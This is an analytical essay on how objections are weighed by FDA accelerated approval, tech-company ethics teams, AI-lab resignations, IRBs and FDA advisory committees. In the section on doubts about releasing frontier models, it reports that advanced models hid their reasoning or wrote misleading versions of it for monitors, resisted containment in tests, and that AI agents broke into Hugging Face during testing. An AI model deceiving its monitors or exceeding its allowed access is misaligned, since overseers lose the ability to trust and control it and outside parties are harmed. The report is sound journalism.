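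In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat the one successful trial of aducanumab as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA usually follows such advice but is not required to, and it approved the drug on June 7, 2021.

The FDA based its accelerated approval on the drug's effect on plaques instead of its disputed effect on patients' decline. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the agency's drug center, wrote that the drug had reduced plaques in every trial that measured them, and that higher doses and longer treatment reduced them more. The FDA considered this reduction reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen would have to run another trial, and the agency could take steps to remove the drug if it didn't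 work. Cavazzoni acknowledged that the advisory committee had never discussed accelerated approval, so its members had not had a chance to assess the grounds for the decision.

This reasoning is weak because the two trials had already tested the surrogate. Aducanumab cleared plaques in both but slowed decline in only one. Supporters argued that this was because fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full high dose for long enough. They may have been right, but they found this explanation after seeing the results, when it is easy to find some difference between two trials.

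Patients had a strong case for access. Alzheimer's gets steadily worse, so someone who waits years for another trial may be too ill to benefit by the time it ends. People live four to eight years on average after diagnosis, and no new kind of treatment had appeared since 2003. Fortune (2021) reported that patient groups and affiliated industry groups had pushed for approval. Ron Petersen of the Mayo Clinic told Alzforum, an Alzheimer's research news site, that the best path was to approve the drug at once and require proof of benefit soon.

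A person with a fatal disease can reasonably accept poor odds, but they need to know roughly what the odds are. At the high dose of aducanumab, about four in ten patients had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms. Madhav Thambisetty, a member of the committee, called the approval "very surprising, to say the least". Biogen's shares rose 38 percent that day, according to CBS News' *FDA approves Aduhelm, first new drug for Alzheimer's in 20 years*.

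Three members of the committee resigned in protest. In 2024, Biogen stopped selling aducanumab and ended the confirmatory trial, so no trial settled whether the drug works. The company said that it wanted to put its resources elsewhere and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason.

Lecanemab, a related drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by about 27 percent in an 18-month trial of 1,795 people, and the FDA gave it regular approval in 2023. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. The trial is indirect evidence, but it makes the FDA's reliance on clearing plaques look better than it did in 2021. It doesn't undercut the committee's objection, which was that Biogen hadn't shown that aducanumab worked. The committee never claimed that clearing plaques was useless, and its objection was correct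 whether or not aducanumab had some effect.

### Surrogates that saved lives

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a much better surrogate. HIV destroys the immune cells that protect people from other infections, so a drug that reduces the amount of virus acts on the cause of the illness. In March 1996, the FDA granted accelerated approval to the HIV drug indinavir because it lowered viral load and raised immune cell counts.

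The following year, ACTG 320, a trial of 1,156 patients, confirmed the benefit. About 6 percent of those who took indinavir with two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those who took only the older drugs. US deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997 as doctors adopted such combinations. If the FDA had insisted on counting deaths before approving the new drugs, some patients would have died waiting. AIDS activists had raised this ethical objection to caution since the 1980s.

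Early access to drugs has also helped cancer patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2020 added about 76,000 years of life for patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. If someone had successfully argued for delaying those three, patients would have lost about 52,000 years of life.

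### How often accelerated approvals succeed

CAST and HIV are extreme cases, and a reader could pick either one to prove a point. Lists of all drugs approved in a given period are a better guide. Researchers count "indications", or particular uses of a drug, because the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers. After a confirmatory trial, the agency can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one, or the company can withdraw the indication.

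The table compares the figures from Naci and colleagues with two other counts of cancer indications. One comes from a study by Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim, described in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Kesselheim was one of the three advisers who resigned over aducanumab. The other comes from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The three counts overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

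| Source | Approved | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| AACR | 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal* | 1992–2022 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

In Cliff's group, the FDA converted 63 percent of indications to regular approval, although only 43 percent had demonstrated a clinical benefit. The conversion rate therefore overstates how often the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit. Some drugs gained regular approval because they shrank tumors, so the FDA used one surrogate result to confirm another. It converted one indication even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

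Survival is a stricter test. Of the 90 indications that Naci and colleagues studied, 27 had evidence that patients lived longer and 30 had trials that found no such benefit. It is unknown whether patients lived longer in the remaining 33. If they did in all 33, the share of indications with a survival benefit would be 67 percent, and if they did in none, it would be 30 percent.

The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because favorable results tend to come sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that indications with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to gain regular approval, while those without one took 3.70 years. An indication still unresolved after four or more years is therefore less likely to show a survival benefit than a new one.

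A drug that doesn't extend life may still be worth having if it relieves pain or delays a tumor's growth with few side effects. A trial can also miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group later receive other effective treatments. But Naci and colleagues estimate that the drugs shortened patients' lives in four of the 90 indications.

People can use these results to attack or defend accelerated approval. The 76,000 years of life gained average about five months for each of the 179,000 Medicare patients who got early access, a substantial benefit. But nearly half of those patients took drugs for indications with no survival benefit. Medicare paid an extra $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts often treat as good value. The extra cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

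Differences this large make it unreasonable to either trust or reject surrogates as a group. Faster confirmatory trials would help in either case. If early access had lasted no more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost would have fallen to about $179,000 per year of life. Patients would have spent less time on drugs that didn't work, and doctors would have learned sooner which ones did.

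### Why the known company cases mislead

There is no comparable list of disputes inside companies. The public hears about an internal warning mainly when something goes wrong, because that is when employees leak documents, families sue and reporters investigate. An employee whose warning proved mistaken has little reason to publicize it, and the company has no reason to either.

Suppose companies launch 1,000 products over an employee's objection, and the objector is right about 200 of them. Half of those 200 cases become public, but only 2 percent of the other 800 do. The public then knows of 100 cases where the objector was right and 16 where the objector was wrong. Objectors seem to be right 86 percent of the time, although the true figure is 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in publicity would have a similar effect.

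Challenger and the Instagram filters therefore help explain how an objection fails, but they are little help in estimating how often objectors are right. CAST is famous for a similar reason. The lists of cancer approvals largely avoid this problem because they include drugs that are little known outside medicine. They still leave a gap, because when the FDA rejects a drug over doubts about it, the company may abandon the drug, and then nobody learns whether it would have saved lives.

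The lists also don't record who objected to each approval, so they show how often a favorable surrogate led to a real benefit but not how often critics were right. Even a critic with no knowledge of cancer would have been right about at least 30 of the 90 approvals by opposing all of them.

### Where the comparison with products breaks down

Most of the objections to these drugs were scientific. Lown, Rind and the Alzheimer's committee asked whether a drug would do what its supporters expected, which a trial could in principle answer. The ethical objections concerned what to do before that answer was known. Doctors asked whether they could withhold a drug they believed in, and patients asked why they shouldn't decide for themselves which risks to take. A later trial might change a doctor's mind about giving patients a placebo, but it can't settle how much say dying patients should have in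 their own treatment.

The success rates for cancer drugs are therefore weak evidence about objections like the hospital nurse's, and they apply only loosely to objections about harm in companies. Surrogate endpoints in medicine fail mostly because a drug helps less than people hoped, and only sometimes because it does harm, whereas warnings about a filter or a chatbot are usually about harm.

Delaying nivolumab would also have done far more harm than delaying a more agreeable version of ChatGPT. People with melanoma would have lost years of life, while ChatGPT's users would have lost very little. A company that compares its product to a cancer drug to justify a quick launch needs to show that a delay would harm someone.

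The biggest difference is that accelerated approval requires companies to run another trial after launch, although they are sometimes slow to do it. No such duty applied to Facebook's ranking changes or Instagram's filters. Such a trial would also be harder to run on software, because the product can change before the trial ends. Encainide was the same molecule in 1989 as when the FDA approved it, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for only a few days.

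## What staff who raise ethical objections report

Most disputes inside companies never lead to a leak or a lawsuit, but researchers can learn about some of them by interviewing employees. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Both studies describe the industry around 2022 and 2023, when companies were only starting to build generative AI into their products.

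For a more recent study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, who set product priorities and prepare products for release. They also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, about half of whom had the title of product manager.

None of these groups is a random sample, so the interviews can reveal how objections fail but can't establish how often they do. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since people with the worst experiences may be the most eager to talk or the most likely to have signed an agreement not to. Smith and colleagues had funding from Google, and a large technology company sent their invitation to its employees and partners.

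### Evidence from one side

Ali and colleagues interviewed someone they call James, who had interned at a company that depended on engagement. He studied whether the company should make its AI products more responsible by adding friction, meaning obstacles that slow users down. To persuade the company, his team had to show that it would lose more money without the friction than with it. James never saw anyone find evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to looking for it. Without such evidence, the company kept favoring changes that raised engagement.

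Even proof of harm might not have been enough to get a safeguard approved. Suppose an extra click before sharing a post would cost a company $2 million a year in advertising but prevent $5 million of harm to users. If the company would bear only $1 million of that harm, through fines or lost customers, the extra click would fail a test that counted only the company's losses. A team that wanted to raise engagement did not face a similar demand to prove that its feature was harmless.

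James described a single internship, and other companies may ask for less. But participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had similar trouble. One said that a possible harm could not compete with a promise to add 20 percent to the company's main metric by the end of the quarter. Success is also hard to show, because nobody can count the harms a change prevented.

### What a metric leaves out

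Many ethics staff respond by looking for a way to measure ethics, but someone has to decide what to count. A trust and safety worker called Dave recalled early advice that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main metrics.

The ethics team at one social media company wanted to reduce differences in how its platform treated demographic groups. It had no demographic data on users, so it created a metric for how much individual users' experiences differed. Suppose 100 of the platform's 1,000 users reach far fewer people than everyone else. The metric would be the same whether those 100 were a random mix or all belonged to one ethnic minority. Reducing the differences would help them either way, so the metric was a sensible compromise, but no one could tell from it whether the platform was treating a minority unfairly.

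A metric can also lead people to end a discussion too early. When one ethics worker recommended tools for checking how well a model performed for different groups, engineers asked whether the threshold they had to meet was 80 or 85 percent. Often there was no legal standard or clear answer. With a threshold, the engineers would have known when they could stop, but somebody still had to judge whether the remaining gap was fair.

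Some staff avoid ethical language. A doctoral student called Kate told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This works well when the fairer product is also the better one, but when it isn't, the objector needs the ethical argument they have avoided making. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no legal risk and fairness would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done.

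The hospital nurse would make the same mistake if she argued that patients will write less openly, because her managers could disprove that prediction without discussing consent.

### Who makes the decision

Ethics staff have much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Ahlawat and colleagues report that 12 of their 26 participants had little insight into how product teams made final decisions. One company had added a fairness metric to its A/B testing platform so engineers would see it beside the business results. A participant said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem.

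Another participant, an applied scientist, joined a major project three months before its launch. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ethics staff win some disputes. When one team wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a generative AI product, the product team refused to limit a feature it hoped to sell but accepted stricter rules elsewhere. Legal arguments work best. According to one participant, a single lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can overrule any number of executives who oppose it.

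Ethics staff tend to see product managers as having the power to decide, but most of the managers Smith and colleagues interviewed did not see themselves that way. They said they upheld standards set by senior executives, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One manager, Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had approved the AI tool he used. Cornell and PNAS had similarly each relied on someone else before the Facebook emotional contagion study appeared. Some managers may not know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

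In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents said they or their team had struggled because it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI meant. This figure is approximate, because 27 percent said they had faced no challenges, so at least 4 percent must have given both answers. About 80 percent had taken at least one precaution, most often protecting private data. Only 14 percent had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Some respondents may only have used chatbots at work, so the survey doesn't show how many AI products went untested.

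Adversarial testing was much more common at companies with a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues found that the odds of it were 14 times higher at these companies, but they describe this as 14 times more likely, which exaggerates the difference. If 5 percent of people at companies without a policy had done such testing, the same odds ratio would imply 43 percent at companies with one, or about nine times as many. The policy may not be the cause, since companies that take testing seriously are probably also more likely to write policies.

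### Late objections and personal risk

Product teams often consult ethics staff only after they have trained a model and are about to release it. An ethics worker called Gabriel told Ali and colleagues that teams were annoyed by major suggestions so late, and that involving reviewers early would remove most of the anger. But one manager said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, so ethics staff can't always get involved early.

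Delay becomes more expensive as a launch approaches, so a late objection has to concern a more likely or more serious harm to justify waiting. It also leaves the team fewer ways to fix the problem. Collecting new training data may take months, while writing a list of blocked words is much faster. One company rushed out such a list before a public demonstration and broke some of its other systems.

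People who ask for a delay may also put their careers at risk. A product manager called Jae told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on releasing products, so an objection can keep both the objector and their colleagues from being promoted. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Several people told Ali and colleagues that the risks were greater for staff from marginalized backgrounds. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

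These accounts mostly describe fear and pressure, and they don't establish how often companies punish people who object. But fear alone can keep people quiet, so a company that receives few objections shouldn't assume that its employees have none.

### The case for letting product managers decide

The applied scientist who was told to "do your best" still believed product managers should make the final decision. The scientist wanted them to understand the ethical metrics, but thought it was just as important for a model to be useful and affordable. Several other participants also thought their job was to provide information, and said they lacked the background to judge the trade-offs.

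A product manager has to consider what users would lose from a delay, while a reviewer whose only job is to find harm may block too much. But a manager whose promotion depends on the launch has a reason to underestimate the harm. If the company has someone who understands the product but isn't rewarded for releasing it, letting that person decide would address both concerns.

The interviews can't show whether managers or ethics staff have better judgment, because the researchers seldom checked which objections turned out to be right. Ahlawat and colleagues cite two participants who said that people inside the companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI products came out, but nobody counted the known problems that never caused trouble. Managers' predictions also need checking. Dave often heard that fairness work would make models less accurate,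 but he did not find that it did.

Ethics staff sometimes argue against restrictions. At one company, executives wanted to reduce political and civic content across the whole platform to make it more entertaining. The integrity team objected that some of this content was valuable to society.

### Departures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2026, several departures from AI companies drew attention to how these companies handle ethical concerns. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI in July without a public announcement. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, adds that she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no plans to replace her directly. OpenAI responded that no single person or team is responsible for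 AI ethics, and that several research teams consider it as they build models.

OpenAI has a point, since a single ethicist could not review everything it builds. But shared responsibility also let some product managers in the study by Smith and colleagues assume that somebody else was handling the ethics. Ramesh gives no reason for Bakalar's departure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI overruled her.

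In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, the researcher Alex Turner described his efforts to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He wrote a set of limits and oversight rules for government contracts in his own time, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and discussed his concerns with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, nobody evaluated his proposal, and the company quietly signed the deal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

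Turner's objection was specific, and he raised it before the decision. It was largely about the principle of what Google should allow others to do with its AI, so better data on how well the models worked would not have answered it. Turner discusses one possible defense of Google, that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway. Google would then have had to choose between the terms and the contract, but it could still have evaluated his proposal.

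Anthropic's leaders accepted much of one objector's case. Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes his statement that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan to keep building.

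Coxon's objection failed even though an estimate of the risk was available. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10 percent, although this was a personal judgment and not a measurement. The remaining disagreement was about what Anthropic should do. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Continuing may reduce the danger if that works, but it increases the danger if Anthropic's participation mainly makes everyone move faster. Amodei and Coxon could therefore agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to continue.

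### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Employees who have not resigned have similar doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

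Two dozen people can't show how common these views are, because Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees and the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But their concerns rest partly on internal tests in which, according to the sources, the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain. The same models had produced some of the companies' most impressive results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years.

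Passing a safety test may also be weaker evidence that these models are safe. Sources told Mills that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a model did this, its passing would be no more reassuring than the good A/B test results were for the flattering GPT-4o update.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument against reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing.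 A rule that blocked only public releases would not have prevented this.

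## What research ethics boards and advisory committees change

Most of the ethics staff in the interviews could not require managers to answer their objections. A manager could hear an objection and still launch on schedule. Under formal review, work cannot proceed until reviewers have considered the objections, and sometimes they can stop it. Researchers have studied the different forms this review takes in university research, drug approval and some AI grants.

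### How an IRB decides

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including one whose main field is not science and one with no other tie to the institution. The board decides by majority vote. According to *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, it must make sure that a study has a favorable balance of potential benefits and risks, that researchers select participants fairly, and that consent procedures are adequate.

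Research ethics boards treat consent as a separate requirement, so they can reject a study with large benefits and small risks if the researchers don't plan to get proper consent. Objections of principle therefore have a standing in ethics review that they lack in an A/B test.

A board can waive consent only if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare by going ahead without consent. If the hospital's plan to use patients' letters came before a board, the managers might well get a waiver, since many of the patients will have moved or died. But they would have to show that asking the patients was impracticable, even if the nurse could not show any harm. The plan might also never reach the board, because the Common Rule covers research meant to produce general knowledge, and a program for the hospital's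 own use may not count.

Members of a research ethics board weigh risks against benefits by judgment, without a formula. If they refuse a study, they must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that the board has refused.

Under the rules, a board should also disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, even when they are harmful. An IRB could therefore approve a face recognition study because the volunteers are safe, without asking who might use the software afterward.

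### What boards ask researchers to change

Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of cases. So boards routinely act on qualitative objections.

The reviews were less thorough about harm. Half did not compare risks with benefits, and among studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent of the reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Some members may have read the plan, found the precautions adequate and seen no need to discuss them. But a consent form is easy to edit in a meeting, and a board that spends its time on wording may have little left to consider whether the study is safe. A change to the form also doesn't prove that participants understood it better.

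Boards also disagree about identical plans. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* followed one study protocol sent to hospitals in many lower- and middle-income countries. Boards agreed to waive consent at 44 of the 60 sites with data on the question. About a third of the sites required a legal review.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the boards worked under different national laws, but it makes large studies difficult. If each board has a 73 percent chance of granting a waiver, independently of the others, the chance that five boards will all grant it is about 21 percent. Among sites whose boards granted the waiver, 84 percent took part in the study, compared with half of those whose boards refused it. The refusals may not have caused the difference, though having to find and ask every patient gives researchers an obvious reason to drop out.

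Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies conducted at more than one American institution to use a single institutional review board (IRB). This removes disagreement between boards without showing which board was right, and a mistake by the single board now affects every site.

### The missing evidence about harm

Nobody has good evidence of how much harm institutional review boards (IRBs) prevent. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites a 2011 systematic review that found only 43 studies with evidence on how US academic IRBs work. A broader review from 2015, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, covered nearly 200 papers. Just over half examined boards' structure and procedures, about a third examined how boards differed, and 28 percent examined how long reviews took. Injuries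 to participants were not a common subject.

Such injuries are hard to study because when a board stops a dangerous experiment, no one learns how much harm it would have caused. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning low-risk proposals to a full board or a single reviewer, then comparing what happened to participants. Serious injuries are rare in low-risk studies, so the comparison would need a very large number of proposals, and it would reveal little about the risky studies for which review matters most.

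### The case against IRBs

The legal scholar Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that IRBs do more harm than good. He says they delay and distort useful research without evidence that they protect many people, and that they answer to almost nobody. The physician Simon Whitney makes a related case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), but he wants to repair the system.

Their argument about delay is easiest to see with a successful trial. ISIS-2, published in 1988, tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 8.0 percent of patients who received both treatments had died of heart or circulatory causes, compared with 13.2 percent of those who received neither, a difference of 52 deaths per 1,000 patients. If doctors then gave both treatments to 10,000 such patients a month who would otherwise have received neither, each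 month of delay in a trial like this would lead to about 520 more deaths. Delay can be just as deadly when the treatment turns out to be harmful. If CAST had started a month later, doctors would probably have kept prescribing encainide and flecainide for another month.

Critics also point to a project in Michigan, where more than 100 intensive care units used a checklist to prevent catheter infections and cut the infection rate by up to two-thirds. In 2007, the federal office that enforces the Common Rule found that Johns Hopkins University had wrongly exempted the project from full review, and the researchers stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the office let the work resume in early 2008. The hospitals could have adopted the checklist without any review if nobody had wanted to study the results. Meyer and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their survey participants,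 who accepted two safety policies but objected to comparing them.

Researchers also have more ordinary complaints. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that some researchers find boards paternalistic and think members often go beyond protecting participants. Some also object that nobody compiles boards' past rulings, so each new board makes up many of its own rules. Boards can also lack deadlines. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) noted in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* that the European Union set no time limit for boards' decisions on studies outside its drug and device directives.

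### The case for IRBs

Defenders of review boards point to research done before the rules existed, such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them, even after penicillin became available. Defenders also argue that review works mostly by deterrence. A researcher who knows a board will read the plan may drop a dangerous idea before writing it down, so the small number of refusals doesn't show that boards do nothing.

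Deterrence is plausible, but it is about as poorly measured as everything else boards might prevent. The critics' calculation is also weak because it relies on ISIS-2, a trial famous for working. That makes it an unrepresentative example of research, somewhat as Challenger is an unrepresentative example of objections. Most trials don't change treatment as much, and delaying a typical study by a month leads to far fewer deaths.

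The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, members and staff for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). He found that they were conscientious but often disagreed, and he favored making the boards more open about their decisions over abolishing them. The evidence seems to support his view, at least for studies that could seriously injure someone. For a survey or a checklist, review can prevent only minor harm, so even a short delay may not be worthwhile.

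### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA's advisory committees make recommendations that the agency can reject, as it did when it approved aducanumab. The agency also chooses whether to convene a committee and writes the questions. Members are mostly outside experts, along with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They meet in public and usually vote at the end.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. For votes on new drugs, they checked after one year, and again in November 2022, whether the FDA had followed its advisers' recommendations.

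| Committee vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column of results leaves out eight votes because later votes on the same drugs replaced them. After a year, the FDA had followed negative advice as often as positive advice. By 2022, it had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. Among drugs that reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

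A long wait can mean that the objection worked, since the company may have run another trial and returned with better evidence. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at the new evidence. It held second votes on only eight drugs, all of which won support the second time and were then approved. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review, concludes that, to protect its reputation, the agency avoids reconvening advisers before controversial reversals. The counts are compatible with that motive, but also with a wish to save time.

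Advisory committees voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before then. It also approved a long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone, which advisers had opposed largely because they feared people would abuse it. A trial in pain patients is badly suited to test this objection about harm, since the people most likely to misuse the drug may never enroll.

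The FDA and its advisory committees agreed on 88 percent of all the decisions on new drugs (182 of 207). This figure overstates the committees' influence. Committees favored 71 percent of the drugs and the FDA approved 78 percent, so they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated. Agreement above that level doesn't show that the votes changed any decisions, because the advisers and the agency's staff reviewed the same trials. To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA was inclined to decide before each meeting.

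### FDA committees in 2025 and 2026

Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that an FDA advisory committee had reviewed before approval fell from 59 percent to 6 percent in about a decade. The FDA could therefore keep agreeing with its committees at a high rate while consulting them on a much smaller share of drugs.

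In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs because "I don't think they're needed". He argued that the meetings took a lot of work and that the FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters, which gave the public similar information. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that a letter explains a decision after the fact, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides. That difference matters because an objection raised after the decision can embarrass the agency but is much less likely to change the result.

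The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies counted seven on drug decisions. It found that the agency went against three of those seven votes, compared with 16 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to prove much, since at the old rate the agency would go against three or more of them about 9 percent of the time by chance. In one of the three cases, the FDA rejected a drug after a positive vote, so it wasn't simply ignoring warnings.

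No FDA advisory committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and April 30, 2026, when cancer specialists met about two AstraZeneca drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* describes a later meeting on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. On September 30, the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and announced a nationwide search for new members. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who made that announcement, has since resigned, effective December 4. Sara Brenner will replace him, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026), so the policy may change again.

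Who sits on a committee may matter as much as how often it meets. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. In July 2026, a narrow majority of one panel recommended letting specialized pharmacies make four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, and nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Before the meeting, Perrone (2026) had reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some panelists promoted peptides themselves.

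Excluding everyone with an interest can also exclude needed expertise, because the people who know most about a rare disease have often worked with the companies that treat it. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked the FDA to be more open about how it decides whether a member has a conflict. The agency also relies heavily on temporary members for particular expertise. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, they made up half of the voters. The FDA agreed with them about as often as with permanent members, and chance could explain the small difference.

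### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Institutional review boards (IRBs) don't consider harm to society, and AI research often involves no human participants. In 2020, Stanford University began to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, or ESR (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed the review.

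Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about those risks. The institute first uses merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors from different fields then read each one, comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the proposals with the highest scores and asks some of the applicants to respond. When it is satisfied, it recommends releasing the money, though the institute makes the final decision.

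The numerical score records how worried a panelist is and doesn't require measuring harm. When one team proposed an AI tutor, the panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, who would be represented in its data, and whether a tutor trained to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students, without anyone having to estimate how many teachers might lose their jobs.

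Another team proposed noninvasive stress sensing at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology but offered no concrete safeguards, so the panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied with plans for protecting data but didn't address what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features in every paper, and the panel accepted this. It is a much weaker remedy, since an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore the explanation.

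In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. That total can't show whether the discussions fixed the serious problems or the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone.

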